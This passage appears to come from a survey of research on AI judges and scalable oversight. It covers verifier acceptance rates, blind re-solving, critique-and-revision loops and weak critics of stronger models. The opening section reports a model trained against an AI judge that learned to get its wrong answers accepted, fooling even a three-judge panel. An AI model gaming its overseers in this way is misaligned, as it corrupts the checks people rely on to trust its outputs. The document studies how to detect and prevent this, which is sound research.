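Other judges also accepted many of these wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that wasn't used in the training, accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% after. A larger Qwen model went from 57% to 77%. Even a panel of three models from different developers, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained the model against a similar panel, it learned to satisfy all three judges, and the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers by the end.

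The amount by which a judge can overstate a system's accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. With p again for the system's accuracy, and t and f for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, the judge accepts a share p × t + (1 − p) × f of all answers, so

acceptance rate − p = (1 − p) × f − p × (1 − t) ≤ 1 − p

In the main experiment p was about 0.21, so the difference could be at most 79 percentage points, and it measured about 74. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the difference after training was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the remaining errors. A more capable system makes fewer errors for a judge to miss, but the judge isn't necessarily better at finding them.

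The effect doesn't always appear. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both author and judge, and the judge's acceptance rate rose clearly in only three runs.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then told the judge to solve the problem again and to reject if uncertain, which helped only a little. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing anything helped much more, even though it could see the system's answer the whole time.

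| How the judge worked, after the model's training | Share of wrong answers it accepted | Questions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the answer in front of it | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| The same, with an instruction to recompute | 71.9% | 128 |
| Wrote its own answer first, with the system's answer visible | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solved the problem without seeing the system's answer | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The judge that solved problems blind also accepted 97% of correct answers, so it hadn't simply become stricter. Auditors sometimes use a similar method, developing their own estimate to compare with a company's.

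The low rate of false positives has a simple explanation. Suppose every problem has one right answer and the judge accepts only answers identical to its own.

1. Take a problem on which the system's answer is wrong.
2. The judge accepts that answer only if its own is the same.
3. In that case, the judge's own answer is wrong too.
4. The judge therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets such problems wrong itself.

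If s is the judge's solving accuracy on these problems, then

f ≤ 1 − s

The judge solved about 93% of problems when it worked alone, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. The measured rates, 1.0% and 1.2%, are well below this because two solvers who both make mistakes usually get different wrong answers. The judge that Zhou told to recompute accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times the limit. It can't have been working independently, and Zhou concludes that the answer it was shown influenced its recalculation.

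The limit is accurate only if the estimate of s is accurate. The problems a system gets wrong tend to be harder than average, so a judge that solves 93% of all problems may solve a smaller share of these.

Zhou also trained the model on blind verdicts instead of the ordinary judge's. Over three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The private answer stopped the model from learning to deceive the judge, but the model's accuracy at arithmetic hardly changed.

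There are two reasons to be cautious about generalising from these results. First, the judge in the main experiment was far more able than the system it judged. Both were the same model, but the system had to answer in the restrictive format and got about 20% right, while the judge could solve 93%. Scalable oversight is meant to address the opposite situation, where the system is more able than its judge. Second, some of the benefit may come from having more room to reason. In the experiments with Gemma, the blind solver could write up to 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge had 256.

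### Judges that can't solve the problem

Writing a private answer first can make a weak judge worse. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and had various judges choose which to keep. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, its acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded their actual success rate by 59 percentage points. Committing to a solution before judging increased this gap to 64 points, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong. For an 8B judge, committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

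Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a similar threshold with 11 judge models and 21 tasks. Each judge first answered the questions. It then graded other models' answers twice, once by ordinary reasoning and once with its own answer as a reference. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the reference improved grading only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between tasks. They also warn that a judge with a wrong reference may reject a right answer because it doesn't match.

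In ordinary judging, all 11 judges accepted more answers than were correct, by between 11 and 22 percentage points on average. Some large models often failed to reject wrong answers to MMLU Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves, so they didn't apply knowledge they had. The judges were mostly stronger than the models they graded, so the experiments don't show how well they would judge stronger models.

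Perhaps a judge without a reference always depends on its own ability to solve the problem, whether or not anyone asks it for an answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, call this implicit re-solving. In their model, the judge works out an answer that is right with probability c and accepts whatever agrees with it. If there are k possible answers, and the judge's errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, then

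true-positive rate = c

false-positive rate = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

The judge is better than chance only if c is greater than 1/k, the success rate of guessing. To test this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judge answers to research-level mathematics questions with five options. When answering the questions itself, Sonnet got 27% right, compared with 20% for guessing, and its scores as a judge separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance). On factual questions, it got 57% right, and its judging scored 0.74 on the same scale. Four judges from other developers showed the same contrast between mathematics and facts.

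Implicit re-solving can't fully explain how models judge. Davidson and colleagues' models could recognise facts that they couldn't produce, and Razin and colleagues trained a reward model that could rank routes through a network but couldn't find them. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's success at answering a question and its success at judging other models' answers to it. The correlation was weak in 25 of 33 cases, and became strong in most cases only when the judge used its own answer as a reference. Chen, Wei and colleagues restrict their claim to questions with a single answer and no easy check, such as looking for a wrong unit or a faulty step in a proof. Where such a check exists, a judge can do better than its solving ability suggests.

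### The cost as the capability gap widens

Requiring the system's answer to match the judge's own can make the judge reject correct answers. For example, a judge that solves 30% of problems would reject 70% of the system's correct answers if its successes are unrelated to the system's.

Suppose this judge, which gets 30 problems in 100 right, oversees a system that gets 90 right. It accepts 27 of the system's correct answers and rejects 63. If wrong answers rarely coincide, it also rejects all ten of the system's errors, so 63 of its 73 rejections are mistakes. In practice, the judge and the system probably find the same problems easy, which helps a little. But the judge can match at most 30 correct answers, so it must reject at least 60 of the system's 90. As the system improves, a larger share of the judge's rejections are mistakes.

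When there are many possible answers, as with a long calculation, an answer that even a weak judge reaches separately is still probably right, because two independent solvers rarely make the same mistake. This method may suit a laboratory that can discard most of its results and wants to be sure of the rest. The method fails on multiple-choice questions. With four options, the formula gives the same judge a false-positive rate of 0.7 / 3 = 23%, so the judge accepts wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. The method also fails if the judge and the system have learned the same misconceptions, since the judge can then accept up to 70% of wrong answers, the limit given by f ≤ 1 − s.

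This works only if the overseer keeps its own answer private. If the overseer replaces every answer that differs from its own, all the final answers are the overseer's, and accuracy falls from the system's 90% to the overseer's 30%. Requiring the system to resample until it matches the overseer gives the same result more slowly.

### Questions with many right answers

Even a perfect judge does badly by comparing answers with its own private answer if the question has several correct ones. Suppose a task has ten equally good solutions, and the judge and the system each pick one at random. Their picks will match one time in ten, and the judge will reject a correct answer the other nine times. Chen, Wei and colleagues leave such open-ended tasks out of their study. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to something broader than an answer, such as a marking scheme or a set of tests, but didn't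 try it.

The judge would then have to describe every acceptable answer in advance, which is much harder than judging one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fitted. The researchers scored both tasks from 0 to 1, penalising wrong inclusions and omissions. The smallest of four Qwen models scored 0.60 at judging and 0.26 at listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48.

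Tests for code had the same weakness. The researchers asked models to write tests from a description of what a program should do, then ran the tests on programs known to be right or wrong. The Qwen models' tests caught at least 94% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. The same models did far better when they judged the programs directly. The researchers also looked more closely at 164 sets of tests by one of the models. Of these, 70% ran properly but rejected a correct reference program because the model had worked out the wrong expected result. Other tests checked for requirements that weren't in the description.

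A person who reviews the judge's list or tests may not notice what is missing. Chen, Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had models look for them. The models found wrongly included words six to seven times as often as missing ones. To find a missing word, a reviewer has to work out the acceptable answers again rather than just check the ones listed.

When GPT-5.1 had time to reason, its listing of words became almost as good as its judging, but its tests for code didn't improve. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much better tests when it could reason, though they were still worse than its direct judgments. The models did best when they could turn a simple rule into a short program and run it, which gave nearly perfect results even with small Qwen models. An overseer that can state what makes an answer acceptable should therefore write the rule down instead of listing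 answers, but for much open-ended work nobody has such a rule.

Another remedy is to discard any set of tests that rejects a program known to be correct. Before this filtering, the tests rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. Afterwards they rejected 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. Running the known program to correct the expected results made many of the discarded sets usable. Both remedies require a correct program, which for a new task may be what the overseen system has been asked to produce.

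### Attachment to one's own answer

A judge with its own answer may rely on it even when instructed to use another. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judge models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. In some trials, they replaced the reference with a wrong answer. The task was still a simple comparison, but the judge had to make it without relying on its own knowledge.

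Many judges couldn't reliably grade answers against a reference that conflicted with their own beliefs. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96% with the original references to 36% with randomly swapped ones. The judges often rejected candidates that plainly agreed with the reference they had been given. The loss almost disappeared when the researchers used the judge's own mistaken belief as the reference, so the judges understood the task, and the conflict with their beliefs misled them. Larger models weren't consistently better, and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

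Some newer models did much better. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every set of questions. On the science questions, the ordinary version of a Qwen model lost 49 points, while a version that reasons at length before answering lost 14.

A judge that refuses to endorse a false reference, which can look like good judgment, will also refuse a true one that is newer than its training data. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell which has happened. This matters for human oversight because people often supervise an AI judge by giving it the answer or standard they want it to apply.

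Zhou's judges seem to have had the opposite fault, accepting the answer in front of them too easily. The type of question may explain the difference. A model has no stored answer to a new arithmetic problem, so a neat solution can sway it, but its training data covers famous people and basic science many times over. Lee and colleagues found that judges disregarded the reference more often when the swapped-in name was well known. Making a judge commit to an answer first should therefore help most where it has to calculate, and could do harm where its memory is strong but out of date.

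A judge might also favour its own work when no reference is involved, but the evidence is mixed. Zhou cites an earlier study in which a model gave inflated scores to answers it had written itself. Davidson and colleagues cite another in which language models preferred stronger models' answers to their own, though they couldn't have written answers as good. This bias would do the most harm in an overseer that can replace a better answer with its own.

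## Experiments on critique and revision between equally able models

If a critic is about as able as the author, or is the same model under a different instruction, it probably has little knowledge that the author lacks. Its critique might still help by giving the output a second look, but resampling might help just as much.

### How the loop works

Most experiments use some version of this loop:

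1. The author writes a draft.
2. The critic approves the draft or describes what is wrong with it.
3. The author reads the description, usually alongside the earlier drafts, and writes a revision.
4. The critic reads the revision, and the loop repeats until the critic approves or the author runs out of rounds.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) limits critique and revision to 15 rounds. The loop returns the first draft that the critic approves, so a lenient critic can end it on a wrong draft. A harsh critic sends correct drafts back for revision, which may introduce errors.

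In a critique and revision loop, the critic has to spot that a draft is wrong and describe the error correctly, and the author has to be able to use the description. Stechly and colleagues tested these three abilities separately. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the critic shares the misconception behind the draft, the revision may only rephrase the mistake.

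Like replacement, revision gets riskier as the author improves. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, r the share of wrong drafts that the loop repairs, and b the share of correct drafts that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × b

The loop therefore helps only if r / b is greater than p / (1 − p). This means r has to be more than 1.5 times b if the author is right 60% of the time, and more than nine times b if the author is right 90% of the time. If the checker never rejects a correct draft, b is zero and the loop can't lower accuracy, though it may still do worse than resampling.

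### The dispute of 2023

In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, with no extra training or outside help. They reported that models could often improve their own output this way. Later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on school arithmetic, common-sense questions and questions that require facts from several articles, and found that models without outside information often failed to improve their reasoning.

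These findings conflict less than they seem to. Stechly and colleagues point out that some work on self-critique, including Self-Refine, used tasks without a definite right answer and had another language model score the results. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) note in *CRITICBENCH* that Self-Refine brought no improvement on mathematics either. A model can check whether a paragraph mentions a required word by rereading it, but it usually has to redo a calculation to check it, and it may repeat its mistake.

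Some of the confusion came from using "self-correction" to mean different things. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates revision that relies on the model alone from revision guided by search results, program output or people. Improvement from outside help doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes.

### GPT-4 with an exact checker

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds: the Game of 24, the network-colouring puzzle (graph colouring), Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised, so an action might be called "succumb".

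GPT-4 first criticised its own answers. An exact checking program then replaced it as the critic. In some of these later tests GPT-4 received feedback, and in others it started over each time.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises and approves its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
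| Exact checker reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Exact checker names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Exact checker names every error | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, exact checker | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Up to 25 fresh attempts, exact checker | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse on three of the four puzzles, and graph colouring shows why. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 accepted only 5 of 118 correct colourings (a true-positive rate of 4%). During self-critique, it therefore sent most of its correct answers back for revision. Its critiques also mentioned links that weren't in the network. In the Game of 24, it sometimes rejected an expression after correctly calculating that it equalled 24.

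With the exact checker, GPT-4's accuracy in graph colouring rose from 16% to 38% when the feedback was only that its answer was wrong. Naming the first error gave 37%, naming every error gave 34%, and 15 fresh attempts gave 40%, so neither describing the errors nor including past failures in the prompt helped. Fresh attempts also used fewer tokens, because the prompt didn't grow with each round. The checker was essential, since taking the most common of 15 answers without it gave only 14%.

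In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld experiment, the model solved 87% of problems when told its first error, compared with 60% when told only that its answer was wrong and 72% when given 25 fresh attempts. They conclude that the level of feedback made very little difference, which plays down a gap of 27 problems in 100 between the two kinds of feedback, too large to put down to chance. Valmeekam and colleagues had earlier seen a smaller difference in the same direction, with 43 of 50 problems solved when the checker named the first error and 37 of 50 when it didn't. They too described the influence of detailed feedback as minimal.

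Results on Mystery Blocksworld suggest an explanation. The checker named the same kinds of errors there, but GPT-4 solved 8% of the problems with that help and 10% without it. A model that has read about stacking blocks can understand an error message saying that another block is in the way, but it can do less with one saying that "succumb object a" requires "pain object" to be true. Scores this low make any difference hard to detect, but they fit the idea that describing an error helps only an author who understands the description.

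### Scoring a critique by its revision

In CriticBench, Lin, Gou and colleagues scored 17 models as critics in the simplest way, by checking whether their verdicts on answers were correct. They also measured how well most of the models answered the questions themselves and corrected other models' answers. Models that were better at answering tended to be better at judging and correcting.

The models were weakest at correction. About 48% of the answers were right to begin with, and only four of 15 models raised that share when given worked examples. GPT-4 raised it to 70%. When the models revised only the wrong answers, GPT-4 fixed about half of them and GPT-3.5 a quarter. GPT-3.5 finished with 61% of all the answers right, slightly below the 63% it got by answering from scratch, even though nearly half had been right before it started. The wrong drafts seem to have misled it. Models were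 better at correcting code than at correcting answers that depend on small details, such as counts of objects.

Whether a critique reaches the right verdict is a weak guide to how useful it is to an author. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people rate critiques from CriticBench and found that 81% contained the right verdict. The raters judged about a third of those critiques poor, but they judged about three-quarters of the critiques with a wrong verdict good.

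In RealCritic, a model reads a solution, criticises it and writes a corrected one, and its score is the share of corrected solutions that are right. Tang and colleagues tested six models on eight sets of mathematics and science questions. When models criticised their own solutions, five of the six got worse, by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points. The sixth, o1-mini, improved by 3.3 points. It was an early OpenAI reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

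The average for o1-mini depends heavily on two sets of questions where its first answers were unusually bad. On one, it started at 68%, while the other models started between 87% and 94%. Without those two sets, self-critique would have lowered its average by about three points. Its score on university-level science questions fell 28 points, mostly because it changed correct answers.

All six models did better with other models' solutions, raising the share that were right from half to between 55% and 66%. But this doesn't prove that the critiques helped, because a model can ignore the solution it is given and solve the problem from scratch. GPT-4o reached 55% by correcting others' solutions and 59% by answering the same questions directly. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and checked the outputs to discourage this shortcut. RealCritic also has the same model write the critique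 and the revision, so it doesn't test whether the critique would have helped a different author.

### Errors that models correct only in others' work

A model may fail to correct its own error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error. In the other, the error appeared in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model carried on from there. Tsui then calculated

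blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for users' errors. A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Some of the errors were as simple as claiming that 1 + 1 is 3, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

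Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own planted errors slightly more often than the user's. Their training examples contain many passages that reconsider earlier steps. The older finding that models can't detect their own mistakes may therefore no longer apply to planted errors in current models.

Planted errors exaggerate the problem, because the model didn't make them. When Tsui showed models errors they had actually made, presented as someone else's work, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. On this evidence, an overseer that is a second copy of the author can catch some of the errors the author let through, but will miss most of them. The remaining errors may also get harder to correct as models get stronger. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than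 stronger ones, whose mistakes were deeper.

### Revising a draft or starting again

Showing a model its own failed draft can make its retries worse. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small coding models up to eight retries on each of 378 short programming tasks. Every retry began from the original task, and Verma varied what else the model saw. The columns give each model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

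| What the model saw before each retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The task alone | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

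Test results seem to raise the smallest model's score by 12 points compared with no retries, but they lower it by six compared with the same number of fresh attempts. The contents of the test results made no measurable difference at any model size.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Across six model configurations, the harm was smaller when the model's first attempts were better. Starting afresh is better than revising a bad draft, but a good draft that fails may need only one changed line.

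Stronger models can benefit from seeing a failed draft. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts with five successive ones in which the model saw its earlier answers. On two sets of coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 17 to 26 points better with successive attempts, even though the only feedback was that its code had failed. It could apparently work out the reason from its own code. Two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, changed by at most 3.3 points. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its retries after a failure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

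Models also differ in how well they act on a correct description of their errors. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count or a required last word. After each draft, a program listed every rule the text still broke, and the model could revise up to eight times. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, met all the rules in 99.8% of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and the weakest model in 17.4%.

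The larger model did not always do better. When Jiang and colleagues gave two models the same drafts to bring to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76% of them and the larger Qwen3 14B on 17%. Using a clear and complete description of a draft's faults is nearly a solved problem for the best current models, at least with rules this simple. Getting such a description is harder, because few overseers have a program that can list everything wrong with a piece of work.

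### Choosing among the system's own alternatives

Best-of-N selection falls between judging an output and replacing it. The overseer chooses which output to use, but can't add errors of its own to the options because the overseen system generates all of them.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) applied this to coding agents. Before the agent carries out an action, such as editing a file or running a test, a small model scores it. If the score is high enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent proposes several more actions from the same point, and the small model picks the best. The researchers trained the small model on examples that a much stronger model had labelled.

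They tested the method on 500 repair tasks from real software projects. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, the results were:

| Who chose, and when | Tasks solved | Cost relative to the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| The agent's own model, among three finished runs | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| The agent's own model, among three actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| An untrained small model, among three actions at every step | 76.4% | 2.26 |
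| The trained small model, at 3.4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| A perfect judge, among three finished runs | 82.2% | 3.00 |

The trained checker's gain of 1.7 points is modest, since results varied by about a point from run to run. The cost figure also treats the small model as free. With a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was again 1.7 points. In a test on 202 of the tasks, a version of the trained checker did best when it intervened at fewer than 1% of steps. When it intervened at every step, results were slightly worse than with no checking. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the checker was trained to compare very different actions, while an agent's own proposals often differ only slightly.

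Models have difficulty choosing among the outputs of an equally able system. A perfect judge would have gained 6.7 points by picking from three finished runs, but the agent's own model gained only 0.4. The correct patch was often among the three, but the model failed to pick it.

How the alternatives are generated also matters. In another test, the researchers told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. Success fell to 70.2% with three proposals and 69.2% with five. These were single runs, but the drop is larger than the usual variation. The way the agent moved from exploring the code to fixing it also changed, and Zou and colleagues think having to invent alternatives disrupted its work. Sampling the same agent several times avoids this problem, because the agent doesn't need to know that anyone is comparing its proposals.

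### When a description adds something

Whether a critique is better than another attempt depends on why the author failed. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability q and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 30%, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time. A reliable checker will find that success, so a critique can add little. If q is 1%, the chance of a success in five attempts falls to 5%. When the author keeps failing because it lacks information about some requirement, a critic that has that information can help far more than extra attempts.

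Yen and colleagues tested such a case. The tasks came with detailed instructions and a hidden list of requirements for a good answer. The researchers took the requirements that each model's first answer missed and measured how many its best later answer met.

| What the author received | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only fresh attempts | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a notice of failure | 34.4% |
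| A critique by a model that hadn't seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

Critics who knew no more than the author helped no more than a fresh attempt did, while critics who had seen the requirements doubled the share that authors repaired. The latter were working from the marking scheme, so the last row shows the value of the information, not of a critic's skill. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that self-critique can't supply knowledge the model doesn't have. An overseer has a similar advantage if it has talked to the customer, run the program or read a document that the author hasn't.

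Even a well-informed critique may not lead to a successful revision. In one task, the assistant was a strength coach for women, and the user played for a men's netball team. The assistant had to refuse to write a training plan because of the user's gender, and say so. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused but cited the netball team as the reason. It then reworded this refusal four times without giving the required reason. Yen and colleagues had another model classify 842 revisions from several kinds of task. It classed 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. Many revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the earlier draft had met.

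A critic therefore needs to know something that the author is unlikely to discover by trying again, and the author must be able to use it without damaging the rest of the work. In the online shop, a capable author told only that the rating function had failed would probably find the empty list by running the code. But the author could rewrite the function many times without learning that the shop's owner wants the page to show "no rating yet" instead of a zero. A critic who has asked the owner can explain that in one sentence, even if it couldn't have written the function.

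## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system they oversee

A weaker model that reads a stronger model's answer usually has no information the stronger model lacks, unlike a critic who has asked a shop's owner what to display. The weaker model often couldn't have done the task itself. Its comments might still prompt the stronger model to recheck the part of its answer that needs it.

### A weak critic and a stronger author

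Jin and colleagues tested their proposal for weak critics by running the whole sequence of the strong model's answer, the weak model's comment and the revision 16 times per question. They tested Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) paired with Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, a set of writing instructions that a program can check. They also tested a pair of Qwen3 models (8 billion and 1.7 billion) on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools.

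| Task | Method | One answer | Any of 8 | Any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Strong model alone | 50.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| | With weak critiques | 52.0% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | Strong model alone | 61.6% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| | With weak critiques | 72.1% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| AIME | Weak model alone | 40.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| | Strong model alone | 71.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| | With weak critiques | 75.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

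Replacing every AIME answer with the small model's own would have cut the score from 71.7% to 40.0%. Replacing only the answers it rejected might have done better, depending on whether it met the break-even condition for replacement. As a critic, the small model did no visible harm and may have helped. The rise to 75.0% on AIME amounts to two problems out of 60, and the rise on GPQA Diamond to about three questions out of 198, so either could be luck. Of the single-answer gains, only the one on IFEval is large.

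The last two columns report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k final answers is right. Somebody still has to pick out the right answer, which a weak overseer may be unable to do. On multiple-choice questions, a critique can also raise pass@k merely by making the strong model's answers more varied. Random guessing among four options would hit the right one at least once in 16 guesses 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.99. On GPQA Diamond, pass@16 rose by 6.6 points and the score for one answer by only 1.5, as one would expect if the critiques mainly added variety.

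The critique method also uses more computation. The strong model writes twice for each revised answer, so eight revised answers use at least as much computation as 16 plain ones. In that comparison, the revised answers still score higher on GPQA Diamond (86.4% against 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%), but lower on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%).

### The critique or the second look?

Jin and colleagues never had the strong model revise its answers without a critique. Their baseline only samples more first answers, so it can't show how much the strong model would have gained from rereading its work.

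Their experiment with bad critiques suggests that it would have gained a lot on IFEval. For each question, they looked for a run in which revision had turned a right answer into a wrong one, took the critique from that run, and attached it to all the first answers. Even with these "worst" critiques, pass@16 on IFEval was 88.0%, so about ten of the 13 points gained remained. Some of the critiques may have been harmless, because not every question had a run in which revision did damage. But a model can also check IFEval's instructions by rereading its text. On GPQA Diamond, where rereading helps less, the worst critiques eliminated the gain and left pass@16 at 83.3%.

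Saunders and colleagues had included the missing control four years earlier, though the same model wrote and critiqued the summaries. Their model revised summaries either with a critique or from the summary alone. Revising with a critique produced better summaries only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Making eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. Small models gained little or nothing from either method.

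Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, varied the critic and the author separately on writing tasks. An AI judge rated a larger critic's critiques more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. When a larger author received the same critiques as a smaller one, its revisions improved much more. This is encouraging for weak overseers because it suggests that using a weaker critic makes little difference to the revisions. However, Kim and colleagues note that able authors might improve their drafts whatever the critic writes. They then trained a critic with 8 billion parameters to write comments that a particular author could act on, and it outperformed a critic with 120 billion parameters that lacked this training. AI judges scored all of these results.

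*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that critiques matter. The researchers changed only the critic, keeping the same author model, a Qwen coding model, and the same number of revisions. The author model solved 7.9% of a set of competition programming problems on its first attempt.

| Who wrote the critique | Solved after one revision | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled |
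|---|---|---|---|
| The author itself | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| A copy of the author trained as a critic | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all the programs. Both rows include a second look, so the difference between them must come from the critiques. The critic earned rewards in training whenever the revised program passed its tests, but the critic couldn't see any tests during evaluation.

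The same critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than itself. It raised GPT-4o's success rate by up to 23.5% in relative terms over repeated rounds, compared with up to 106.1% for the author model it had trained with.

These rates show why a weak critic may stop being useful as the author improves. In one round, the trained critic led the author to fix about 5% of its wrong programs and break about 11% of its right ones. This helped only because more than nine in ten programs were initially wrong. Revision helps when r / b > p / (1 − p), where r is the fix rate, b is the break rate and p is the share of programs already right. With r = 0.05 and b = 0.11, p must be below about 31%. Repeated revision at these rates would move the share of right programs towards 31%, whether it started above or below. Xie and colleagues avoided much of the damage by stopping as soon as the critic approved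 a program. After three rounds, 15.2% of the programs were right, and the share broken had not grown. A more capable author may also ignore bad advice more often, which would lower b.

Two other experiments compared critiques with resampling. In *Critique-RL* (2025), one answer followed by a critique and a revision beat a majority vote over 12 answers from a model trained directly on the task. *RefCritic* (2025) used a critic with 14 billion parameters to supervise stronger reasoning models on the 2025 AIME problems. For one of them, QwQ, the critic beat a majority vote over 32 samples by 1.5 percentage points. The 2025 AIME has 30 problems, so this gain is less than half a problem on average.

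In *CritICL* (2026), the strong model answers only once, after reading examples of mistakes that a weak model tends to make on similar questions, along with critiques of those mistakes. The strong model did less well when the critiques were generic, when they were matched to the wrong type of mistake, or when it saw the weak model's wrong answers without critiques, so the content of the critiques mattered. However, the weak model contributed only the mistakes, and another model wrote the critiques.

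### Training the author on weak critiques

Jin and colleagues also wanted the strong model to keep the benefit once the critic was gone. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, repeats these steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
4. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
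5. Training teaches the strong model to behave, without the critique, as it does when it can see the critique.

For a question x, a first answer y and a critique f, the last step reduces

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y before t) )

Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next token at position t, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. The loss is zero if reading the critique would not change the model's probabilities.

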